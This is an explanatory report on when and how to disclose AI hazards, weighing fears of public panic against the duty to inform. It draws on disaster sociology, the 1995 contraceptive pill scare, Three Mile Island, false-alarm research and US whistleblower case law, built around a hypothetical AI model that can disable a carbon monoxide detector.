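# Public alarm and the disclosure of AI hazards: how courts and officials weigh panic against the duty to inform

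## What is weighed when an AI hazard is disclosed

An AI hazard is a capability, behaviour or weakness of an AI system that could cause serious harm, whether or not it has yet done so. At first, usually only a few people know about it, such as staff at the company that built the system and perhaps an outside researcher or a regulator. Disclosure means telling someone outside that group, such as a regulator who has not yet heard, the people at risk or the public. Governments and companies have long had to decide whether to disclose hazards involving floods, medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and one reason they commonly give for silence is that the news would cause panic. Most of the law and research on that reason comes from those older hazards. Only part of it carries over to AI, because publishing what an AI system can do may help someone do it, whereas a flood warning does not make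 a flood more likely.

Suppose a company is testing a new AI model before release. An engineer finds that the model can hack a popular internet-connected detector for carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas from faulty boilers that people can't see or smell. The model can silence the detector while its light stays green. Three million homes have this detector. The manufacturer confirms the flaw and expects to take ten weeks to fix it. The engineer knows of no injuries. A basic battery-powered detector with no internet connection costs twenty dollars and is not vulnerable to this attack.

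Four people may have to decide what happens next. The developer's chief executive chooses first, and could tell only the manufacturer, tell a regulator as well, or tell the owners. If she tells nobody else, the engineer must choose whether to go over her head, and will want to know whether that would be a protected disclosure, meaning a warning that an employer may not legally punish an employee for giving. An official at the product safety agency who hears of the flaw must decide whether to warn owners before a repair exists. If the agency stays silent and a journalist demands its file, or if the company sacks the engineer, a judge may have to rule, perhaps years later and knowing the outcome. The engineer understands the evidence best but hardly understands the owners, and the reverse is probably true of the official.

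The engineer has repeated the test on twenty detectors from ordinary shops, so the concern is justified, meaning that the evidence available at the time supports it. It stays justified even if nobody ever attacks a home. Owners who hear of it will feel alarm, which is fear or worry at learning of a hazard. Their alarm may be proportionate, as it is for an owner who worries enough to spend twenty dollars.

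### Over-reaction, misuse and embarrassment

Disclosing an AI hazard carries at least three risks, which need different remedies. People who want to keep the hazard quiet often speak of these as a single "risk of going public."

An over-reaction is an action that does more harm than anyone could expect it to prevent, given what people knew at the time. An owner who throws away the detector and doesn't replace it has over-reacted, because they have given up protection against every ordinary gas leak to avoid a remote attack. A legislature that bans all connected safety devices because of one flaw has also over-reacted. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* (Maor, 2019) defines over-reaction by governments as a policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits. It counts perceived costs and benefits as well as objective ones, so over-reaction is partly a matter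 of fact and partly a matter of interpretation. A precaution against a danger that never arrives can look foolish afterwards but still have been sensible given what people knew when they took it.

Panic is much narrower. It is flight or other self-protection so unreasoning that it disregards other people and makes matters worse. Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard, two American specialists in risk communication, insist on a similarly strict meaning. Sandman and Lanard (2003), in *Fear of Fear*, retell a favourite story of risk managers, about a mother who ran after her child's school bus to get an apple out of the lunchbox. She had just heard that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on some apple trees, might cause cancer. She over-reacted, but she put herself in only slight danger and nobody else in any, so on the strict definition she did not panic. It is hard to say what panic over a carbon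 monoxide detector would even look like. (How often people panic in real emergencies is a question of evidence, for the next section.)

Misuse risk is the chance that disclosed details help someone cause the harm, whether or not the public is alarmed. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for it. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm or enables someone to do it. Several of Bostrom's subtypes apply to the detector. The exact steps that silence it are a data hazard. The news that a model can do this is an idea hazard, because knowing that something is possible may be all the guidance a capable person needs. Even if the weakness had been on a technical forum for a year without being noticed, a headline about it would be an attention hazard, since it would show an attacker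 which of many possible avenues to try. Bostrom points out that concealment is also risky, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at suppression may conclude that the secret is worth having.

Owners need the brand name and the advice to buy a second detector, while an attacker needs the method. An official can therefore leave the method out of a warning with almost no loss to owners. The warning will still reveal the idea of the attack, and AI may be a harder case than most because anyone with a comparable model could ask it to work out the missing steps. How much protection the omission gives depends on who else has such a model and how soon others will.

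Bostrom's term is so broad that it can cause confusion. The typology also includes the distress caused by bad news and the reputational damage caused by embarrassing facts. A manager who calls the engineer's report an information hazard could mean that it would help attackers, upset customers, or merely make the company look careless.

Bostrom notes that embarrassment can wipe billions of dollars off the value of a brand. In the invented case, the developer wants to launch its model next month, the manufacturer has detectors to sell, and the official's agency approved the device two years ago. None of them can comfortably give these interests as the reason for silence, because the obvious reply is that the owners' lives matter more. It is much easier to say that the public would panic, because this makes the speaker seem to be on the owners' side. A piece on crisis communication in Medical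 Xpress (2020), from the first months of the covid pandemic, described how people in charge sometimes frame anxiety as panic and use it as an excuse to withhold information, offer over-optimistic scenarios or silence those who voice concern.

Sandman and Lanard think officials who make this substitution often believe it. People who keep taking precautions after an official has announced that a risk is small signal that they do not trust the announcement, and officials may be tempted to see this as irrational. Sandman and Lanard also suggest that some crisis managers project their own suppressed anxiety onto the public. This is a conjecture drawn from consulting work, but it would explain why some of the officials they describe see panic both in a crowded shop and in an empty one. Claims about misuse deserve the same suspicion. Bostrom observes that policies restricting information have often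 served special interests, and people whose status depends on access to secrets have their own reasons to consider publication dangerous.

### What a warning can gain

The most obvious benefit of disclosure is that people can protect themselves. For twenty dollars, a household is safe from the attack during the ten weeks when nobody can repair the flaw. Sandman (2018), writing about product labels, adds a second reason to disclose. People who hear the warning and keep the old detector have at least accepted the risk knowingly.

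Disclosure also helps with repair. It lets the manufacturer fix the flaw and lets other developers check whether their own models have the same ability. A firm whose customers are waiting for a fix also has a reason to finish it in six weeks instead of ten. Disclosure improves accountability too, though more slowly. People need to know that the model could do this before they can ask why the developer found out so late, or why the agency approved a safety device that a stranger can switch off.

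Sandman puts the most weight on trust. One example is Dengvaxia, a vaccine against dengue, a tropical disease. It protects children who have already had dengue, but it can make a later infection more severe in children who have not. The Philippine government began a mass vaccination campaign in 2016 and, as far as Sandman and Lanard could find, did not tell parents about that possibility. When the manufacturer published stronger evidence of it in late 2017, public anger grew until the government cancelled the campaign, and confidence in the safety of vaccines in general collapsed. Sandman would have told parents the odds and let them choose, though he concedes there is no proof that this would have worked. The broader argument is that a fact revealed after years of concealment seems more serious than it would have if people had heard it all along, and people also learn that the authorities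 hid it. The longer the authorities stay silent, the harder it becomes for them to admit the fact.

### The argument that officials fear fear too much

Sandman and Lanard make the fullest case for telling people frightening things. They agree with officials that the public should not be frightened unduly, but argue that it is equally important to frighten people *duly*. In their view, officials wrongly assume that all fear is close to panic, and so want a public that is alert and prepared but unafraid. Their example is a 2003 article in *The Lancet* on SARS, the respiratory disease that spread that year, which called for communication that would improve personal protection "without inducing raised anxiety and fear". Sandman and Lanard think this is impossible, because fear is what makes people put other business aside and take the precaution.

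Sandman and Lanard also argue that a warning adds little to overall human misery. In their view, most people have a fairly steady amount of fearfulness that they move from one object to another, so a warning mostly redirects worry that would otherwise have gone to crime or pesticides. They admit that this is a metaphor, and it should probably be treated as no more than that. Their practical advice is better supported. People bear fear better when they have something to do and something to decide, and when their leaders treat the fear as legitimate. False reassurance, in which officials describe a danger as smaller or more certain to be harmless than the evidence shows, has the opposite effect. In *Crisis Communication II*, Sandman and Lanard (2004) even say that withholding bad news and over-reassuring people can make panic more likely.

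Sandman's later column goes beyond dangers that deserve some fear and asks about true facts that will alarm people *more* than they should. Disclosing such facts raises concern by bringing the hazard to mind, but it also lowers concern by giving people control and a reason to trust the source. Sandman expects the calming effect to be stronger in most cases. Where it is weaker, and people make worse choices because they know the truth, Sandman still advises telling them, on the grounds that long-run trust is worth more than the better choices they would otherwise have made. That position is hard to hold when the worse choices lead to deaths, and Sandman accepts that they may do real harm. Bostrom, who takes no side, may offer the best support for it. He suggests that the strongest reason for uncompromising openness may be that norms of truthful reporting are fragile and convenient exceptions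 weaken them.

Grace (2021), writing about AI for the research group AI Impacts, holds that people act less on a risk when others are watching, which biases conversation about AI towards nonchalance. If so, someone who tones down a warning to avoid alarm may be guarding against an overreaction to which the audience was not prone. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) argued that people who do not recognise a danger will never find the means or the will to prevent it.

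### The argument that fear does damage of its own

That contributor was answering the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in 2018 that false alarms can do worse than cause unnecessary precautions. In his account, fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003. He also argued that a speculative danger draws concern away from a proven one, because attention is finite and people tend to worry equally about disasters they can picture equally well. He considered fatalism the worst effect, since people who conclude that humanity is finished have no reason to give anything up to save it. Pinker included annihilation by AI in his list of false alarms, but his argument about fear does not depend on that 2018 judgement.

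The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) that when strong emotions are involved, people focus on how bad an outcome would be and lose sight of how likely it is. The legal system frequently responds to the resulting fear, he argues, which can lead to bad policy. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) adds that frightened people exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures. The Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* raises a similar concern about AI policy and examines the incentives behind alarming claims, while granting that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue levelheadedly. Maor argues that politicians may also over-react deliberately, for instance to pander to opinion or to appear well informed, and keeping the public calm would not prevent this.

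Pinker's historical examples prove less about disclosure than they seem to. Both were false claims that the public could not check because governments kept the evidence secret, and more openness might well have discredited them. Pinker also grants that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Sandman and Lanard grant that trying to scare people who are already very frightened can backfire, and that fear can push people in denial further into it. They also say silence would make sense when the risk is not very serious, or when it is serious but the public has no role in responding to it.

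So the disagreement is largely about how good the evidence is and what the audience could do with it. In the detector case, both favour telling the owners, because the engineer has solid evidence and the owners have a cheap remedy. If the engineer instead had one ambiguous test hinting that some future model might disable many kinds of safety equipment, and households could buy nothing to protect themselves, Pinker's points about finite worry and fatalism would have some force. Even then, a regulator could order more tests and other developers could run their own, so the argument for telling them would remain much stronger than the argument for telling the public.

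It helps to take the decision in steps, which the following sections cover in order. The first step is to estimate how people would react to a warning, and the second is to ask whether the evidence justifies the concern. The third is to weigh the claims for secrecy, including through the public interest test, which freedom of information law uses to weigh the reasons for release against the reasons for withholding. If those claims fail or succeed only in part, someone has to decide whom to tell and when. Where misuse is a danger, the answer is often staged disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail at different times. How to word the warning is a separate choice. *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy* (Sandman, 2002) lists candour versus secrecy as one dilemma and how alarming to be as another. The last step is to judge the decision afterwards without hindsight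 bias, the tendency to treat an outcome as if it had been foreseeable. The report then applies all these steps to disclosures of AI hazards between 2019 and 2026.

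## Estimating how people will react to a warning

An official who is thinking of warning the owners of the carbon monoxide detector has to predict how three million households will respond. Some will spend the twenty dollars, a great many will do nothing, and a few may throw the old device away without replacing it. Sociologists have gathered evidence on behaviour in emergencies since the early 1950s, mostly to find out whether people panic. Economists and medical researchers have measured how much people lost by reacting to particular warnings, which may matter more to this official.

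### How often people panic

Panic in the strict sense, unreasoning flight that disregards other people, is rare and short-lived, and usually involves only a handful of people. Quarantelli's *The Sociology of Panic* (2001) reports that scholars agree on this, though they agree on little else about the word. Quarantelli, an American sociologist, had studied panic since the early 1950s, when he worked on a University of Chicago team that interviewed disaster survivors. He later co-founded the Disaster Research Center, whose researchers studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance in them, according to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*.

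The sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) cites the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which began in 1944 and studied the effects of air attack on German and Japanese cities. Its researchers recorded terror and anguish in places that firestorms and atomic bombs had destroyed, but they found little chaos apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

Much of the popular belief in mass panic goes back to the 1938 American radio play about an invasion from Mars. Hadley Cantril's 1940 study of the audience concluded that the listeners who panicked lacked "critical ability". Quarantelli points out that only about 12% of the audience even remotely believed the play was news, and that Cantril's stories of people fleeing came from newspapers, not from the survey. A Swedish station later unintentionally provided a better test when it broadcast a fictitious news programme about a nuclear plant accident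 that had sent radioactive clouds over southern Sweden. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues then surveyed the population systematically and found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

The Swedish case is strong evidence against trusting early press reports of panic, but weaker evidence about how people behave once they accept that a danger is real, because most listeners never believed there was one.

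Norris Johnson studied people caught in a night club fire that killed 160 and a crush at a rock concert that killed 11. Most felt strong emotions but kept cooperating and making sensible decisions. Mawson (2005) likewise concludes that people facing physical danger tend mainly to help one another. Such research relies heavily on survivors, who may prefer to remember themselves as considerate, and it lacks accounts from those who died. Still, researchers have found similar results in floods, fires and bombing, and flattering memories seem unlikely to explain them all.

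An official can also check whether the circumstances make panic likely. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists four conditions that must usually occur together. People believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing fast, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. People with no way out, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to panic, because they see no escape route. None of these conditions applies to a household that reads a warning about a faulty detector.

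### Why people wait

People who receive a warning usually check it before they act on it. They look out of the window, ring a relative, try another channel and ask the neighbours what they are doing. Disaster researchers call this milling, and it can use up much of the time the warning was meant to provide. Mawson argues that people do this because, under threat, they first look for familiar people and places, so a family will often gather all its members before anyone leaves the house.

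People are also slower to react to a possible danger when others around them seem calm. In an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, smoke poured into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who sat alone reported it. When students sat with two people who were secretly working for the experimenters and ignored the smoke, only one in ten reported it. Grace draws on research like this to argue that onlookers bias people towards nonchalance about AI.

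It is sometimes sensible to delay acting on a warning. A Swedish listener who phoned a friend before packing the car would have learned that the nuclear accident was fiction. But because people delay, an official who expects them to panic will tend to issue warnings too late. If the repair for the detector takes ten weeks and the agency spends eight of them worrying about panic, many owners who intend to buy a second detector will not have done so by the time the repair arrives.

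### Officials who panic

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) look at the people in charge instead of the public. They propose that elites, people whose position gives them power over others, can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. Their examples include their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", which seems right. Examples chosen to illustrate an idea cannot show how often officials panic, or whether they panic more than other people would in the same position. The idea is useful mainly as a check on forecasts. A householder who over-reacts throws away one detector, but a frightened minister can order every household to do the same. An official estimating the harm that alarm could do should therefore include how colleagues are likely to react, which most forecasts of public panic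 leave out.

### What the narrow definition leaves out

The finding that panic is rare depends partly on what counts as panic. Quarantelli deliberately leaves out financial panics, which economists study separately. Another sociologist, Neil Smelser, defined panic in 1963 as "collective flight based on a hysterical belief", which let him include investors who rush to sell. Some disaster researchers have wanted to drop the word as a technical term since about 1980. *Can We Agree on Panic?* (Aguirre, 2025) still discusses the difficulties it causes.

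Many harmful reactions to a warning involve no flight and no disregard for others. Depositors who queue to withdraw their savings may be reasoning well, since the last in the queue could get nothing, but together they can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. Another example is someone who quietly stops taking a medicine. An official can therefore be right to worry about how the public will react, even when a sociologist truthfully says that people will not panic.

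*A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* recounts a case in which an official feared this kind of panic. In 1965 Isabel Gal, who was investigating the birth defect spina bifida in Surrey, began writing to Bill Inman, a doctor working on drug safety for the British government. Gal suspected hormone pregnancy tests, which women took as pills. Inman privately agreed that the tests were "not essential". But they were chemically similar to contraceptive pills, and he later recalled thinking that a media scare could "cause panic among women using oral contraceptives". He feared that women would stop taking the pill, and someone advised him not to discuss the matter.

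Inman was recalling this years later, so he may have made his motives sound neater than they were. But his prediction about how people would behave was reasonable, and a British warning tested it thirty years later.

### The pill warning of 1995

In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills, which contain desogestrel or gestodene, doubled the risk of blood clots in the veins compared with older pills. The warning went out in letters to 190,000 doctors, pharmacists and directors of public health and in an emergency announcement to the media, according to *Knowing Your Chances* by Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues. The Independent's *Anatomy of a Pill scare* reported the Chief Medical Officer's advice that women on these pills should carry on with their current course and see a doctor before finishing it, because the risks of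 pregnancy were far higher than those of any pill.

Martin, Hilton and Kerry, in *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use*, analysed prescriptions from 100 general practices and found that overall pill prescribing barely changed, because most women switched to another type. The Independent, reporting on a study of official statistics, suggested that perhaps one user in twenty gave up the pill. That study estimated that the scare led to 30,000 more conceptions and 10,000 more abortions than expected.

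Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, made the most careful attempt to separate the effect of the warning from other influences. Conceptions vary with the seasons and drift from year to year, so a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. They therefore compared the change in conceptions from before to after October 1995 with the change over the same months a year earlier. In the five months after the warning, conceptions were 7.4% higher than that comparison predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2% to 10.7%. Abortions were 9.5% higher (4.2% to 15.1%) and births 6.9% higher (3.9% to 10.0%). They ran the same analysis for October 1996 and October 1997, when there was no warning, and found no significant jump. For October 1993 they found rises in conceptions and births of up to 2%, which were often not statistically significant, and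 no effect on abortions.

Estimates of the number of extra abortions vary widely. Gigerenzer and colleagues give 13,000 in England and Wales over the following year. Abortions there rose from 163,638 in 1995 to 177,495 in 1996, according to The Independent's *Health*, so the figure of 13,000 attributes nearly the entire increase to the warning. The increase that Del Bono and colleagues found would be roughly 6,000 abortions in the first five months. Estimates of the share of extra pregnancies that ended in abortion also differ, from about half in Gigerenzer's account to a third in the official statistics study and a quarter or less in Del Bono's. It seems safe to say that the warning led to several thousand abortions that would not otherwise have happened, but the evidence probably doesn't support a much more exact figure.

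#### Twice the risk of what?

Women heard that their pills doubled the risk of a clot. That is a *relative* risk, the risk on the newer pills divided by the risk on the older ones, and it doesn't show how large either risk is. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that, on the evidence of the time, about 1 in 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot, compared with 2 in 7,000 on the newer ones. The increase in *absolute* risk, which is the difference between those figures, was 1 in 7,000. A woman who knows both figures can also work out that the risk doubled.

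Absolute figures can also move as the evidence improves. In *Combined hormonal contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2014), the British regulator reported the outcome of a European review of the evidence and gave estimates of how many women in every 10,000 would have a clot in a year:

| Women | Clots per 10,000 women a year |
|---|---|
| Not pregnant and not using such contraceptives | 2 |
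| Using older pills containing levonorgestrel | 5–7 |
| Using pills containing gestodene or desogestrel | 9–12 |

The relative risk is still 1.5 to 2.0, so the concern behind the 1995 warning was justified. But the estimated difference between the pills has grown from about 1.4 clots per 10,000 women a year to about 4 or 5. The regulator attributes its higher baseline rates mainly to rising obesity and to better diagnosis and reporting. If 100,000 women switched pills, they would avoid about 14 clots a year by the older estimate and about 45 by the newer one.

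Relative figures sway professionals too. In a review of experiments that Gigerenzer and colleagues cite, 91% of Danish general practitioners would recommend a drug when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction in risk, but only 63% would when they saw the same benefit in absolute terms. News that an AI model doubles an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous task also needs to include the absolute chances, because doubling could mean a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 or from 40% to 80%.

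#### Who over-reacted

Switching pills required a visit to the doctor and removed a small risk, so it was a sensible precaution. Stopping the pill without using other contraception was an over-reaction. It could even increase the risk of clots that women were trying to avoid, because pregnancy carries a higher risk than the third-generation pill does.

The reaction also differed between groups of women. Del Bono and colleagues found that abortions rose by 12.7% among women under 20, while the rise in conceptions among women aged 36 and over was too small to distinguish from zero. Births rose by 10.0% among women outside the labour force and by 8.3% in the most deprived quarter of areas, against 5% to 6% elsewhere. Young women also moved away from the newer pills more than older women did, although their risk of a clot was lower to begin with.

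The warning also did some good. Hollander, in *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link Between Third-Generation Pills*, reports that women on the pill had fewer clots afterwards than researchers would have expected if nobody had switched. Not every extra birth was a harm either, since some of the parents were presumably glad. Even so, this is about the best-documented case of a true warning causing serious damage, and it did so without anything resembling mass panic. About 95% of users behaved reasonably, and most of the harm came through the remaining 5%.

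### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Two days later Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. NIRS, an American group that campaigns against nuclear power, says that this advice covered about 3,400 people and that as many as 200,000 left. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated from its own survey that about 144,000 left, which is 39% of the people living within fifteen miles and more than forty times the number the governor had advised to go.

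The ratio of 144,000 to 3,400 slightly overstates how surprising the evacuation was, because anyone planning for 3,400 departures should also have counted the young children's parents and siblings. But most of the 144,000 people who left lived outside the five-mile circle or had no small children. NIRS calls it an "evacuation shadow" when people leave without official advice to do so.

Those who left mostly drove to friends or relatives and came home within about a week. Most told the Commission's interviewers that they had left because the situation seemed dangerous and the information was confusing. Thornburgh had first urged people within ten miles to stay indoors, then a couple of hours later advised some people within five miles to leave. Over the weekend, engineers worried publicly about a hydrogen bubble in the reactor. Little radiation turned out to have escaped, so nearly all these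 journeys were unnecessary in hindsight. But experts were still arguing about whether the reactor might explode, so a family twelve miles away that spent five days with a cousin had not obviously over-reacted given what anyone knew then.

The case suggests that advice to a small group will influence everyone who hears it. If a regulator tells hospitals to stop using a certain AI model for reading scans, then accountants, schools and pharmacies that use the same model will draw their own conclusions. A forecast that counts only the hospitals could be wrong by a large factor, as the forecast in Pennsylvania was.

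### Warnings that come to nothing

Officials also worry that a false alarm will make people ignore the next warning. Hurricane and tornado researchers have the best data on this, and their results are mixed.

Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, surveyed coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes threatened them within a few months in 1996. Many South Carolinians had prepared for or fled a storm that then struck further north. The first false alarm had little influence on what residents decided the second time, and few of them mentioned it as a reason for staying. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared the share of American tornado warnings in each area that were false alarms with deaths and injuries when tornadoes did come. Their results were more worrying, as a rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm share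 was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

These findings may be compatible. A hurricane warning lasts for days, and residents can watch the storm turn away on television, so they can see why the forecasters were worried. Tornado warnings are far more frequent, give people only minutes, and usually end without explanation. The two studies also measured different things, since Dow and Cutter asked people about their decisions while Simmons and Sutter inferred behaviour from casualties.

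*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to pay to treat a town's roads against ice. They followed the advice less often when it had produced many false alarms, but the effect was moderate, and a slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved their decisions.

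Warnings about AI hazards are probably more like tornado warnings in that, when nothing happens, the public often cannot tell whether the danger never existed, a quiet repair removed it, or attackers did not bother. An agency that warns owners of the detector and then says nothing more will lose some credibility even if the warning was correct. It will probably lose less if it reports the completed repair. On the hurricane evidence, a single warning that comes to nothing is unlikely to do much harm either way.

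### How people react to news about AI

People who hear a flood warning can move to higher ground, but people who learn that an AI model can help amateurs make a toxin, or that a laboratory has lost track of what its model is doing, usually have no comparable way to protect themselves. The detector is an unusually easy case because people can buy a remedy for twenty dollars.

Some of the disaster research should still apply to AI warnings. People will check a warning before they act on it, most will do little, and journalists may report a panic that isn't happening. The findings about mutual aid are less certain to apply, because they come mainly from people who shared a place and a danger and could see who needed help. Someone who reads on a phone that their bank's software has a weakness decides alone what to do, much like the women who read about the pill.

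When people have no protective action to take, they may react in ways that disaster sociologists seldom studied. For example, investors may sell shares in the company concerned. Newspapers can measure this reaction faster than any other, and it is easy to overrate as a reason for silence. If the hazard makes the company worth less, the lower share price is accurate, and silence only causes people who buy before the disclosure to overpay. Selling does wider damage when it forces others to sell or spreads to a bank or insurer that people depend on.

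Customers may also abandon a service. The pill case is probably the best guide here, because the harm depends on what people use instead. Someone who leaves one chatbot for another loses very little. But if a flaw in an unrelated function leads a clinic to switch off software that catches dosing errors, the clinic may harm patients unless a pharmacist takes over the checking.

Legislators may write hasty rules, which is the reaction Sunstein and Maor worry about. It fits Clarke and Chess's category of elites who panic, since the public doesn't draft legislation. Such rules can outlast the alarm by many years, so one written in a fortnight to deal with a single model could still bind developers long after that model has gone out of use.

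#### Experiments on AI risk messages

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They tested the common complaint that talk of AI destroying humanity draws attention away from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Participants in the three main groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about threats to human existence, immediate harms or benefits, depending on their group, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

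Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third). On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that fell just short of significance after correction and did not reappear in the third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

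This is evidence against Pinker's claim that a speculative danger crowds out a proven one, at least for individual readers over a few minutes. It also fits poorly with Sandman and Lanard's view that people have a fairly fixed amount of fear, which they move from one object to another, since the new worry did not reliably reduce the old one. In the first experiment, reading about extinction even made people slightly more inclined to think AI capable of immediate harm.

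The article may not tell an official much about how people would react to a real warning. Its results are ratings, and a person can rate a danger a quarter of a point higher without doing anything differently. The headlines were also about AI in general. Nobody told the participants that a device on their own wall had a flaw, or that an agency wanted them to do something about it. If five alarming headlines move opinion this little, general talk about AI risk probably won't cause turmoil, but the women of 1995 were reacting to a specific message about a pill they took every day.

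What individuals think also differs from what institutions do. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument for individuals, but notes that they leave open how narratives affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A legislature has limited sitting days, so attention could be scarce there even if it isn't for individual readers.

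Opinion polls taken after an AI incident can show how many people heard about it and how worried they say they are, but they are a weaker guide to behaviour. To predict that, an official would learn more from how many accounts people closed, how many replacement products they bought and how many people called a helpline in the days after the last comparable warning, and from how many had reversed their decision a month later.

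### What to ask before predicting panic

Anyone who claims that a warning would cause panic should be able to say what people would do in response. With the detector, owners could buy a second device, complain to the manufacturer, ignore the news, or take the old device down. Only the last is dangerous. An official who cannot name a harmful action the public might take is predicting only that people will be upset, which is a much weaker reason for keeping quiet.

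Officials can then estimate how much harm the harmful action would do, which may show that a warning would endanger more people than it protects. Suppose that after the warning 900,000 households buy the second detector, while 150,000, or one in twenty, take the old one down and buy nothing. The same share may have given up the pill. A detector matters only when there is a leak, and leaks are about equally likely in both groups. Leaving aside the chance that the warning itself helps attackers, it protects more people than it endangers only if attackers would otherwise have silenced more than one detector in seven (150,000 divided by 1,050,000). If only 3,000 households take the old one down, the threshold falls to about one in 300.

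So the result depends heavily on a small group whose size the official probably doesn't know, and hardly at all on general anxiety among the other owners. Testing the message on a few hundred people, using an invented brand, would probably reveal a reaction that one person in twenty has, but it would miss one that only one in a thousand has. It would also show whether people understood that they should leave the old detector where it is.

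Some reactions are easy to reverse. A household can put the detector back up, and the families who left the area around Three Mile Island went home. An investor can buy the shares back, perhaps at a loss. A pregnancy or a bank failure is much harder to undo, and a bad law may take years to repeal. An official should accept a fairly large chance of reversible mistakes to warn people in time, but should be much more careful when even a small minority could do something permanent.

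Finally, the people harmed by the reaction to a warning may not be the ones the official has in mind. Officials tend to imagine an average member of the public, but the pill warning did the most harm to teenagers and to women in the poorest areas. With the detector, the people to worry about are those for whom twenty dollars is a lot of money, and tenants who hear that the device is faulty, take it down, and wait for a landlord to replace it.

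## Deciding whether a concern is justified

The engineer who found the flaw in the carbon monoxide detector repeated the attack on twenty devices. Most people who warn of a hazard have less evidence than that. Companies and officials usually decide in private whether it justifies the concern, and never publish their reasons. Judges publish their reasons, but they mostly consider the question after an employer has sacked someone for speaking out.

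Some of the most detailed American rulings concern federal employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits a federal agency from punishing an employee for disclosing information that the employee reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Judges use that last phrase to separate a warning from speculation.

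### Chambers and the missing patrols

In 2003 Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols the federal parks, monuments and parkways around Washington. The White House budget office had decided not to seek more money for the force. In remarks published on 2 December, Chambers told the Washington Post that a shortage of officers had made the public less safe. The same day she emailed similar complaints to an aide on the congressional subcommittee that funds the force. That evening her supervisor, Donald Murphy, told her to give no more interviews without clearance. Three days later he put her on leave, and in July 2004 the Department of the Interior dismissed her on six charges of misconduct.

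Chambers appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints against their agencies. In 2006 the board called the case a classic policy disagreement and held that her remarks would be protected only if no reasonable person could defend the policy she was criticising. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this in 2008, holding that the standard applies to claims of gross mismanagement and that someone who reports a danger to safety does not lose protection because the danger comes from a policy choice. The board's view would have been a serious obstacle to warnings about AI under similar laws, since an employer can describe almost any decision to release a model as a policy on which reasonable people differ.

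The court told judges to consider how likely the harm is, when it may occur, and how bad the consequences would be. When the case returned, Judge Dyk (2010) explained in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* that, under the Act, likelihood and timing determine whether a danger is *specific*, and the nature of the harm determines whether it is *substantial*. The Act does not protect employees who disclose a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions." Employees had won earlier cases by pointing either to harm that had already happened or to detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. In one, a worker reported that sandblasting had made him cough up blood.

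Chambers had told the reporter that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which now often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court found the harm certain because the accidents had already happened, which also settled the question of when it would occur. The harm was also serious in nature, since more road accidents plainly endanger the public. Chambers had also named a cause, the cut from four officers to two.

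Chambers needed only a reasonable belief, not proof that the missing officers had caused the accidents. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer could reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out. Her experience in public safety and Murphy's admission that police staffing could affect road safety both counted in her favour. By this standard, an AI engineer who sees an alarming result once and could repeat the test in an afternoon ought to repeat it, because the second result is a fact the engineer could readily find out.

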